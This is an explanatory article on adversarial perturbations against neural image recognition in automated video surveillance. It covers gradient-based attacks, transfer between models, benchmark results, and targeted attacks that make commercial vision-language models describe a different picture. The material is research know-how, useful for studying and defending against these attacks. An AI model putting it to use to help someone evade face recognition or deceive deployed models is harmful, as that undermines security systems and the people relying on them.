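# Adversarial robustness of neural image recognition in automated video analysis

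## How video recognition works and how an adversarial image is computed

Automated video analysis uses software to find people, vehicles and events in camera footage and report some of them to a human operator. Current systems rely on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to many millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on labelled examples. These networks work well on clear footage, but an attacker can compute a change to an image, often one too faint for a person to notice, that makes a network produce a wrong result. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example.

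The weakness matters because people no longer watch most footage themselves. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, put the number of installed cameras at more than one billion, while a single operator in a traditional monitoring centre has to watch dozens of streams at once.

### From the camera to the reviewer

Suppose a man parks outside a gated yard and walks up to the gate in view of a camera. The camera sends compressed video, which software decodes into frames. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel in a colour frame has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, between 0 and 255.

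Many systems analyze only a sample of the frames, mostly to reduce computation. *Large Language Models for Video Surveillance Applications* (2025) describes a pipeline with an adjustable frame rate, higher for fast-moving scenes and lower for slow ones. In tests of *CoDecide* (2026), a method for decoding less of a video, detecting objects took 40 milliseconds per frame, while decoding took 0.7 to 4.2 milliseconds. Analyzing only selected frames sped up processing by factors of 8.1 and 11.5 on two surveillance datasets.

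The sampled frames go to a detector, a network that finds objects in an image and gives each a box, a label and a confidence score. For the scene at the gate, it might return one box labelled "car" and another labelled "person". The system drops boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. If no box for the man remains, later stages that work from boxes cannot analyse him.

A tracker then links the boxes in successive frames that belong to the same object, often by how far they overlap, and outputs a numbered track. NVIDIA's *Application Architecture*, the documentation of a widely used industrial toolkit, lists a primary detector, a tracker that assigns unique IDs, and secondary classifiers for the attributes of detected objects. Some systems have no tracker. City Sentinel, a six-module system built from open-source parts (Shabir, Fatima and colleagues, *City Sentinel*, 2026), analyses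 every frame separately and therefore logs a person who leaves and comes back as two events.

Identification uses the cropped boxes. For a face, a network converts the crop into an embedding, which in City Sentinel is a list of 512 numbers. The network is trained so that pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The system compares the list with those of enrolled people and returns a name if the similarity exceeds 0.35 (identical lists would score 1). For a number plate, one model locates the plate and another reads the characters. Separate classifiers label clothing colour and similar attributes. The system attaches the resulting name, text or label to the track.

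An event classifier receives a short clip instead of a single frame because it needs movement to distinguish the man trying the gate from the man breaking it. The classifier that Dumitru and Spînu trained takes up to 32 frames from a two-second window, crops them to 224 × 224 pixels and returns "normal", "fight" or "vandalism". Rules then determine which results become alerts. In their system, a weapon or a fire must persist over several frames before it triggers an alert, and the software suppresses repeated alarms about the same subject for a set time.

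In the last step, a person reviews the software's result. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure for facial recognition alerts. Software checks that the image of a passing face is good enough and compares it with a watchlist. If it finds a possible match, it shows both pictures to a trained member of staff, who decides whether to approach the person and records the decision. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document* calls this step adjudication. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes one such alert near Victoria station. Officers stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go, and police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions.

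The reviewer sees only the alerts the software raises, so no officer checks the cases where it fails to match a passer-by who is on the watchlist. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide, explains that lowering the match threshold flags more innocent people, while raising it lets more wanted people pass. At the settings two British forces use, independent testers put the chance of recognising someone on the watchlist at 89%, and the chance of wrongly flagging a passer-by at no more than 1 in 6,000 when the list holds 10,000 images.

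Some newer designs merge several of these stages. *VESSI* (2026) gives sampled frames and an officer's question about them to a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. It saves the frames that receive a confident "yes" for human review. Because the input is still a grid of pixel values, an adversarial perturbation can still be applied to it.

### Ordinary mistakes and adversarial ones

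All these models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. City Sentinel matched 91.2% of enrolled faces in good frontal light, about 75% in dim light and 52% when a mask or other object covered part of the face. Its plate reader was less accurate when cars went faster than about 30 km/h or the camera was at more than 30 degrees to the plate. Dumitru and Spînu report fire detectors that respond to clouds and steam, and text readers that confuse the letter O with a zero.

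Errors of this kind are caused by something in the scene, which a person looking at the frame can usually identify. Tests on similar footage give a fair estimate of how often they occur. Many appear in some frames but not others, so waiting for more frames helps. When Dumitru and Spînu required a fire to persist before the alarm sounded, false alarms fell from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1, and the system still caught 23 of 24 real fires. A vote across frames also raised the number of clips with a correctly read plate from 22 to 27 of 33, but it did not help with plates that the reader got wrong in almost every frame.

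An adversarial error, by contrast, occurs because someone has used a model to choose, from all the changes of a given size, one that causes a mistake. The picture can be sharp, well lit and ordinary. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that a standard network recognises with 98.23% confidence. After a change of at most 4/255 of the brightness range in each value, the network gives the wrong label, though a person sees the same bird.

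How an image is changed matters more than how much it is changed, and the clearest evidence is the comparison with random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Much fainter computed perturbations reduced accuracy to 0%. Accuracy on ordinary footage, even low-quality footage, is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under attack. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recommend plotting a classifier's accuracy against the strength of the attack, because the better of two classifiers on clean data may be the worse one under attack.

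Biggio and Roli also point out that the discovery is older than usually stated. In 2004, researchers showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the email readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended the idea to non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). They altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier read it as a "7", and they got malicious PDF files past one type of malware detector by adding as few as five to ten keywords.

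Later in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". In one demonstration, a leading network of the time labelled varied photographs "ostrich" after changes that people could barely see. They also found that an image computed on one network often misled another, an effect now called transfer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a one-line method for producing such images and an argument for why they exist.

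### Loss and gradient

A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each possible label, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Engineers train the classifier using a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If the correct label is "robin", a probability of 0.98 for that label gives a loss of 0.02, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

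The gradient is a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when one number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In training, those numbers are the weights, and the training program repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, until the loss is low.

An attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient in training, also computes this one, with one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attack therefore needs only tools that every developer of neural networks already has.

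Without a limit on the change the exercise would be trivial, since one could replace the robin by a photograph of a bus. The attacker therefore works under a perturbation budget, written ε, the largest change allowed. In symbols, with x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the weights, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation, the problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

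The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) developed attacks for the three most common ones:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to about 3% of the brightness range.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up, take the root.
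- L0 is the number of values changed, however much each one changes.

The same perturbation can be small under one norm and large under another. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values (224 × 224 × 3). If each value changes by 1/255, the perturbation has an L∞ size of 1/255 (about 0.004), an L2 size of about 1.5, and an L0 size of 150,528, the maximum. None of these norms measures what a person notices. For example, shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel produces a large change under all three, but hardly anyone would see it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used L∞ for their experiments and left better measures of perceptual similarity to future research.

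### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy began their explanation with the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. To raise it as far as an L∞ budget allows, add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every product then pushes the score the same way, and the total rise is

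$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots+|w_n|)=\varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of values.

Suppose the weights for the 224 × 224 image have an average size of 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The score then moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, that is enough to raise the probability from 5% to 95%.

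If each value instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, the upward and downward effects nearly cancel, and the typical movement grows only with the square root of n. For weights all of size 0.01, this movement is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015, which shifts a probability of 5% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The signed change is about 388 times as effective as the random one, although both change each value by the same amount.

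The effect on the score depends mostly on the number of values in the image. A handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 values, and the same change with the same weights would move its score by only 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore changed the pixels of such digits by much more, a quarter of the brightness range. A linear classifier that had misread 1.6% of 3s and 7s then misread 99%. Training with random noise of the same size gave little protection, as a neural network trained on digits with that amount randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel still misread 86.2% of the adversarial ones.

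### One step, then many

A neural network has no single list of weights to copy the signs from. The gradient takes their place, since it gives for each pixel value the direction in which the loss rises. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss for the correct label. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (∇ₓL). The sign function reduces each value in the gradient to +1 or −1, discarding its size. The attacker multiplies these signs by ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, adds the result to the image, and clips anything darker than black or brighter than white. With ε at roughly a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values (their typical distance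 from the average), the method made a network misclassify 87.15% of a test set of small colour photographs.

For a linear classifier, the step is exactly the worst change within the budget. For a neural network, taking the step assumes that the slopes at the starting point still hold at the far end. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper's method computes exactly where the pieces meet along a line between two images. It found many pieces between an image and its adversarial version, and more joins along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions. This contradicts the idea that the network is linear around each image. The combined effect of many small aligned changes still helps explain why high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable, but the linear calculation does not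 describe a real network's behaviour along the whole step.

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and look at the slopes again after each one. The standard version is projected gradient descent:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size, usually a fraction of ε. Π is projection, which takes any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range after each step. The procedure is called "descent" because it goes downhill on the negative of the loss. The algorithm in Biggio and colleagues already took a step along the gradient and then returned the image to within the allowed distance.

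For example, a pixel value might start at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 16 and steps of 1.6. If the slope points up at all ten steps, the value ends at 116, which the one-step method would reach immediately. If the slope reverses after five steps, the value climbs to 108 and then returns to 100, a correction the one-step method cannot make.

With these settings, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a common network, ResNet-50, on 1,000 photographs. One step misled the network on 49.2% of them and ten steps on 99.6%, though ten steps require ten gradient computations instead of one.

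The procedure is not certain to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget and each run climbs only one of them. Mądry and colleagues started it from random points around the same image and found that the loss levelled off after a few steps, at a similar height each time. They repeated this 100,000 times for five images from each of two datasets and saw no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though an isolated higher peak remains possible.

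Gradient attacks can also stall where a model's score is nearly flat, because there is no slope to follow. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. Biggio and colleagues found that their neural networks looked much harder to fool than other classifiers because of these flat regions. Once they added a term that pulled each sample towards legitimate ones, the attack worked on those networks too.

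### What the attacker wants and knows

The formulas above describe an untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong answer. A targeted attack seeks a particular one. The attacker computes it in almost the same way, but replaces the correct label with the desired one and steps downhill, so that the loss for the desired label falls. Szegedy and colleagues posed their original problem as a targeted attack, and looked for the smallest change that reaches a chosen label instead of the most damaging change within a fixed budget. Targeted attacks are harder, and Wang and colleagues allow them 300 steps, compared with ten for untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack is enough for someone who wants to avoid a match in a face recognition system, but making the system report a particular other person's name requires a targeted one.

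Researchers measure an attack by its success rate, the share of perturbed images that the model misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, classifies as the attacker chose. The rate means little without the perturbation budget, the number of steps and the model attacked, and it overstates the attack's effect if the model already misread some of the clean images. Detectors need other measures because they can fail in more ways. Guo and colleagues list the disappearance rate, which is the share of objects that a detector misses entirely after the perturbation, and the increase in objects that it reports where none exist.

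So far, this section has assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the victim model, the one they want to mislead (a white-box attack), and can write pixel values directly into the image file. Someone walking past a surveillance camera normally has neither that knowledge nor that access. However, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) found that many adversarial images still misled a classifier when photographed with a phone camera.

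In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the internals of the victim model. Some attackers send the model many images and work from the scores or labels it returns. Biggio and Roli point out that even an attacker who cannot do this usually knows something useful, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its input is pixels and roughly what kind of pictures its developers trained it on. That is often enough to train or download a surrogate model, a stand-in on which the attacker can compute gradients. Biggio and colleagues tested this approach on their malware detectors in 2013. They trained a surrogate on only 100 files, which they had labelled by querying the victim model, and their attacks succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge of the victim.

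## How well perturbations transfer between models

An attacker with a surrogate model can compute adversarial images without querying the victim model. To test whether the images transfer, researchers run a gradient attack on the surrogate, save the result as an ordinary image file, and give the file to models that were not used to compute it.

Saving a perturbed image to a file rounds the fractional brightness values that attack software works with, which can undo part of a faint perturbation. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test the unrounded values instead.

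The success rate also depends on which images researchers count. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, count only the images that fool the surrogate and report the share that also fool the victim. Wang and colleagues report the share of all perturbed images that the victim misclassifies. Suppose an attack fools the surrogate on 800 of 1,000 images, 400 of which also fool the victim, and the victim misclassifies 60 of the remaining 200. The rate is 50% by Gu and colleagues' definition and 46% by Wang and colleagues'. The choice of definition matters most when the victim misclassifies many clean images.

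### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues published their benchmark in February 2026 because earlier studies had used conditions too different for their results to be compared. They reviewed more than a hundred attacks and tested each family of methods on the same 1,000 photographs with the same perturbation limit of 16/255, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless a method required another.

The undefended target models were of two broad types. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50 and the older VGG-16, scan an image with small filters. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to all the others. Wang and colleagues also tested five defended systems.

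The table gives some of the success rates that Wang and colleagues measured for untargeted attacks, in per cent.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| Search for flat optima (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 |
| Random resizing and padding (DIM) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 |
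| Random perturbations and transformations (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 |
| Feature-level objective (BFA) | 98.4 | 94.1 | 52.7 |
| Retrained surrogate (DRA) | 94.3 | 96.8 | 75.3 |
| Four surrogates at once | 99.4 | 100.0 (also a surrogate) | 32.2 |

Going from one step to ten made the attack very effective on its own model but reduced its success on both of the others. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a network that memorises its training examples. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. Most methods for improving transfer try to prevent this. With OPS, one of the best, a perturbation computed on a convolutional network misled a transformer on nine images out of ten.

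Perturbations do not reliably transfer better between models of similar design. One attack computed on the vision transformer misled that network on 99.9% of images and the convolutional VGG-16 on 87.0%, but it misled Swin, another transformer, on only 8.4%.

### What the methods change

The simplest improvement is momentum, a running total of past gradients. At each step the attacker computes

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)\|_1}$$

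and moves each pixel value according to the sign of g instead of the sign of the latest gradient. The denominator is the sum of the absolute slopes, which puts all steps on the same scale, and μ sets how much of the past to keep. If μ is 1 and the scaled slopes for one pixel are +3, +3 and −2, the running totals are 3, 6 and 4. The plain attack would reverse direction at the third step, while the attack with momentum continues upward.

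Other gradient methods look for a flat optimum, a broad region of high loss instead of a narrow peak. They maximise the lowest loss found in a small neighbourhood of the adversarial image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\rho}\;L(\theta,\,x+\delta+n,\,y),$$

where n is a small extra disturbance and ρ its limit. The idea is that another network's loss will have its peaks in slightly different places, so an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the victim's. MEF, the most successful gradient method in the benchmark, approximates this search by sampling points around the image.

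With input transformations, the attacker randomly changes the image before each gradient computation and looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss over the changed versions. DIM resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size. Gu and colleagues report that applying this change more often improves transfer but slightly lowers success on the surrogate. Later methods shift the image, darken it, blend in a little of another picture, or cut it into blocks and rotate them. OPS combines random transformations with random perturbations and accumulates the gradients.

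Feature-level attacks replace the usual loss with one that pushes a network's middle-layer values away from those of the clean image. The last layer scores the network's own list of labels, but the middle layers respond to textures, parts and shapes that other networks also use. The better attacks concentrate on the values that matter most to the classification. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared layers in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023, final version 2025) and found that a middle layer always worked best and the last layer much worse. An attack that used only a plain feature loss did worse than the ordinary iterated attack.

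Attackers can also alter the surrogate. Some methods change only how gradients flow backwards through the network, for example by giving more weight to the connections that skip layers. DRA retrains the network so that its gradients follow the distribution of natural images more closely. A surrogate can produce perturbations that transfer well even if it classifies images poorly. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the altered ResNet-50 with the best transfer to another network (99.5%, against 79.6% for the original) classified only 34.9% of the clean images correctly, compared with 100% for the original.

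An ensemble attack averages the outputs or losses of several surrogates, which reduces the effect of any one surrogate's quirks. Using four convolutional networks instead of one raised the momentum attack's success on the vision transformer from 14.5% to 32.2%. The gain was smaller than that of the best single-surrogate methods, probably because the four networks are alike. MBA, which samples many variants of a network from a probability distribution over its weights, reached 53.7%.

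Finally, an attacker can train a second network, a generator, to output perturbations. Once trained, the generator needs only a single pass for each new image. LTP, the best generator in the benchmark, misled VGG-16 on 99.8% of images and the vision transformer on 53.5%.

### A victim that was already wrong

One of the defended victim models had undergone adversarial training, meaning that its developers trained it on perturbed images that they recomputed as it learned. In the benchmark, it failed on about 40% of images under nearly every weak attack. The rate was 40.0% with a one-step attack, 39.7% with ten steps and 40.6% with momentum, whereas the same three attacks produced failure rates from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16. Because the defended model's failure rate hardly changed with the attack, its failures probably had another cause.

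The most likely cause is ordinary error. Wang and colleagues' success rates include such errors, and their tables don't report results for clean images. Zhao and colleagues' adversarially trained victim model misclassified 22.2% of images when they were clean and 22.1% after the plain iterated attack, so the attack had no measurable effect. The targeted results of the 2026 benchmark also support this explanation. Under nearly all targeted attacks, the adversarially trained victim model returned the chosen label on 0.0% to 0.2% of images, about the rate expected if its mistakes were unrelated to the perturbation.

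If the victim's clean error rate is about 39%, weak attacks add at most a percentage point or two. Strong attacks still raise it substantially, to 60.9% for OPS and 70.8% for DRA, which would mean that they fooled the victim on roughly a third and a half, respectively, of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly. These attacks used a much larger perturbation budget than the victim was trained to withstand. The victim comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020), which trained its ImageNet models against perturbations of 2/255 and 4/255.

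An attacker can also adversarially train the surrogate. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the attack that did this raised the adversarially trained victim's failure rate from 22.2% to 62.0%, while no other attack using a comparable or ordinary surrogate raised it above 26.0%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found the same pattern with 2,000 photographs. Adversarially trained models resisted perturbations computed on standard models but were vulnerable to those computed on other adversarially trained models.

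Most benchmarks use only undefended surrogates, which makes defended victims look safer than they are. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimated the size of this error by letting a simulated attacker choose a defended or an undefended surrogate. The expected loss of accuracy grew 3.73-fold (12.58 percentage points) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 2.15-fold (4.22 points) on ImageNet.

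### Choosing the wrong answer

Targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer, because the victim model has to make one particular mistake out of about a thousand possible ones. Wang and colleagues tested several methods both ways, and the targeted attacks succeeded much less often, even though they ran for far more steps.

| Method | VGG-16, any wrong label | VGG-16, chosen label | ViT, any wrong label | ViT, chosen label |
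|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 98.8 | 19.7 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| Block shuffling (BSR) | 96.8 | 27.2 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Feature objective (BFA) | 94.1 | 4.2 | 52.7 | 1.0 |
| Learned transformations (L2T) | 95.1 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 41.5 |

For targeted attacks, success on the surrogate is an even poorer guide to success on other models than it is for untargeted attacks. SU, a method designed for targeted transfer, produced the chosen label for every image on ResNet-50, but for only 6.2% of images on VGG-16 and 0.9% on the vision transformer.

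L2T, an untargeted method adapted for targeted attacks, is the exception in the table. It searches for the best combination of image transformations at each step, and it averaged 56.6% across all victims, compared with 41.3% for Everywhere, which aims at many regions of the image at once. This result contradicts the benchmark's conclusion, where Wang and colleagues write that purpose-built targeted methods generally beat adapted untargeted ones and name Everywhere as the best.

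OPS made the adversarially trained victim model assign the chosen label to 45.2% of images, more than twice its success rate on the undefended VGG-16. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's summary that all these attacks have limited effect on defended models, so the experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on the result.

Avoiding a match in face recognition therefore looks much easier than impersonating a specific person. However, the percentages do not apply directly to face recognition, because it compares embeddings instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels.

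### Faults in the comparisons

Much of the apparent progress in this field came from weak baselines. Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks from 2018 to 2023 against 11 defences and judged only about half of the earlier comparisons fair. For example, some later input-transformation methods averaged the gradient over many transformed copies of an image, but their developers compared them with older methods that used a single copy. With Inception-v3 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as victim, a 2021 method called VT succeeded on 68.62% of images with 20 copies. DI, from 2019 (the method Wang and colleagues call DIM), reached 65.38% with one copy and 76.46% with 20.

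When all the methods used the same number of copies, DI beat the four later methods in its group. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the variety its changes produce. DI's resizing and padding changed the network's score for its top label by 0.23 on average. Admix's blending changed the score by 0.035 in the opposite direction, and the other methods changed it by less than a hundredth as much as DI did.

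In the 2026 benchmark, Admix averaged 56.6% and DIM 49.6%, but DEM, a version of DIM that averages over several resized copies, beat both with 68.1%. The newest transformations improve even on DEM, with OPS at 91.2%. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer gradient methods, such as AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%), did worse than the older VMI-FGSM (52.7%). They ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use, because many recent gains come from computing more gradients per step.

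The number of steps can also distort a comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks peak within about ten steps and may then get worse, while most other iterated attacks need more steps, so they ran those for 50. Wang and colleagues stopped all untargeted attacks after ten, which may partly explain why the plain attack looks so weak in their table. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the plain attack transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, on 72.7% of images. The two studies also used different images and perhaps different network weights. Wang and colleagues note that a recent update to a standard library's ResNet weights made those networks more robust. Because transfer rates depend on the set-up, comparing them within one study is safer than comparing them between studies.

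A defence can also look strong because researchers tested it against the wrong kind of perturbation. DiffPure adds random noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. This is intended to remove the perturbation along with the noise. Its developers reported better white-box robustness than adversarial training gives. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the plain iterated attack misled DiffPure on 13.1% of images, not far above its clean error of 8.3%. The rate was 62.0% for a generator called CDA and 69.4% for the attack with an adversarially trained surrogate. The added noise masks fine-grained perturbations but not the broad, smooth patterns these two attacks produce. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS misled DiffPure on 88.9% of images. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence could use the same images, so if a white-box test at this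 budget shows high robustness, its attacks failed to find them.

Although every attack had the same perturbation limit of 16/255, nearly all of the 23 attacks altered images more noticeably than the plain attack did, by five measures of image quality. Ten graduate students who compared 3,000 pairs of images rated the generators' output worst, and generators were also among the most transferable attacks. Classifiers labelled almost every image from CDA, one of the generators, "harp".

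*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) proposes stricter rules for measuring transfer. Its main test is an untargeted attack with a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the usual budget, so that general damage to the image isn't counted as transfer. It also scores only images that all the compared systems classify correctly before the attack. This excludes errors on clean images, which inflate the measured transfer to adversarially trained models.

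### Commercial models

An attacker usually cannot know how developers built a commercial model or what images they trained it on. In an early test of this case, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 perturbed images per attack to Google Cloud Vision, an online image-labelling service. The plain iterated attack, computed on ResNet-50, changed the service's top label on 55% of images, and the best generator changed it on 94%. This measure is lenient because it counts any change of label, even to another correct description of the picture.

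Tests on vision-language models can use a stricter measure, because these models describe images in free text. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried to make commercial models describe a different picture from the one a person would see. They paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target pictures and perturbed each photograph by at most 16/255, using only models with public weights as surrogates. The commercial model described both the perturbed photograph and the target picture in up to 25 words. GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success.

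The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of their attack and of the better of the two strongest earlier attacks. The results for the last five models are from a further round of tests in August 2026.

| Model | Best earlier attack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5 | 78.9 |
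| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

Ordinary error cannot explain these success rates, because commercial models almost never describe the target picture by accident. Even the weakest attack in the comparison succeeded on only 0.1% of pairs on average. The rates are also higher than most targeted rates between classifiers, but the tasks differ because a description only has to share the target's main subject, while a classifier has to return one exact label. The attack behind these higher rates also used several surrogates, including versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Many vision-language models use CLIP or something similar to process images.

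Newer models are not consistently more robust. The GPT-5.6 models were harder to mislead than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 was somewhat harder to mislead than Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to mislead than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Older attacks work poorly against some of these models. The title of the 2025 M-Attack paper, cited in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In Jia and colleagues' tests, M-Attack succeeded on 28.5% of pairs with GPT-5.5 and 21.9% with GPT-5.4. The models may have become more robust, but the tests may also have defined success differently. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 was less effective than transfer to open models, and reported results for these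 commercial models only for attacks that combined several surrogates with varied inputs.

Ordinary image compression offers little protection. In a smaller test with 100 pairs per model, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack on the first six commercial models from 85.5% to 80.3%. DISCO, a method for cleaning images, was the most effective of the six defences they tried, but the attack's average success rate was still 58.7%.

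A smaller perturbation budget may matter more. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* measured success rates of nearly 0% for most targeted transfer attacks at a budget of 4/255. It tested different attacks and models from those of Jia and colleagues, so the result does not show how well their method would work at that budget. However, high rates of targeted transfer have so far come from perturbations four times as large.

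## Why the same perturbation fools different models

A perturbation computed on one network fools another only if it moves the image in a direction that also raises the second network's loss. Two unrelated directions in a space with as many dimensions as an image are almost perpendicular, so transfer implies that the networks have something in common, though researchers disagree about what it is.

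### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for the effect of a transferred perturbation. They measured its size with the L2 norm and assumed that the victim's loss changes in a straight line over such a short distance. The attacker moves the image a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, and the victim's loss rises by

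$$\Delta L=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_{\text{victim}}\|_2\,\cos\varphi,$$

where φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the surrogate is the victim itself, the cosine is 1 and the formula gives the white-box result. If the gradients are perpendicular, the cosine is 0 and the perturbation has no effect. The length of the surrogate's gradient does not appear, because the attacker uses only its direction.

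A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, but it is about 39 times as large as a random direction would typically have with any given gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image. Such an image has 150,528 dimensions, so the typical cosine for a random direction is 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026.

Suppose ε is 1.5, roughly a change of 1/255 to every value, and the victim's gradient has a length of 4. A perturbation along the victim's own gradient would then raise its loss by 6, one along the surrogate's gradient by 0.6, and one in a random direction usually by about 0.015. If the victim initially gave the correct label a probability of 98%, the surrogate's perturbation would reduce it to about 54%, while the random one would hardly change it. The attacker could also make up for the poor alignment by making ε ten times as large, as far as the straight-line assumption holds.

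The formula helps explain why smoother surrogates transfer better. A surrogate's gradient has one part that points along the victim's gradient and a perpendicular part that is useless against that victim. If the first part has a length of 1 and the perpendicular part a length of 10, the cosine between the two models' gradients is about 0.1. If smoothing halves the perpendicular part, the cosine nearly doubles, to about 0.2.

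When a perturbation is computed on a complex surrogate model that fits its training images closely, a large part of it tends to be useless against other models, because the surrogate's loss has many narrow peaks that depend on which images it trained on. Demontis and colleagues measured this dependence by retraining the surrogate on new samples of data and calculating the variance of its loss at the attacked image. Regularization, which penalises large weights, smooths the loss and lowers this variance.

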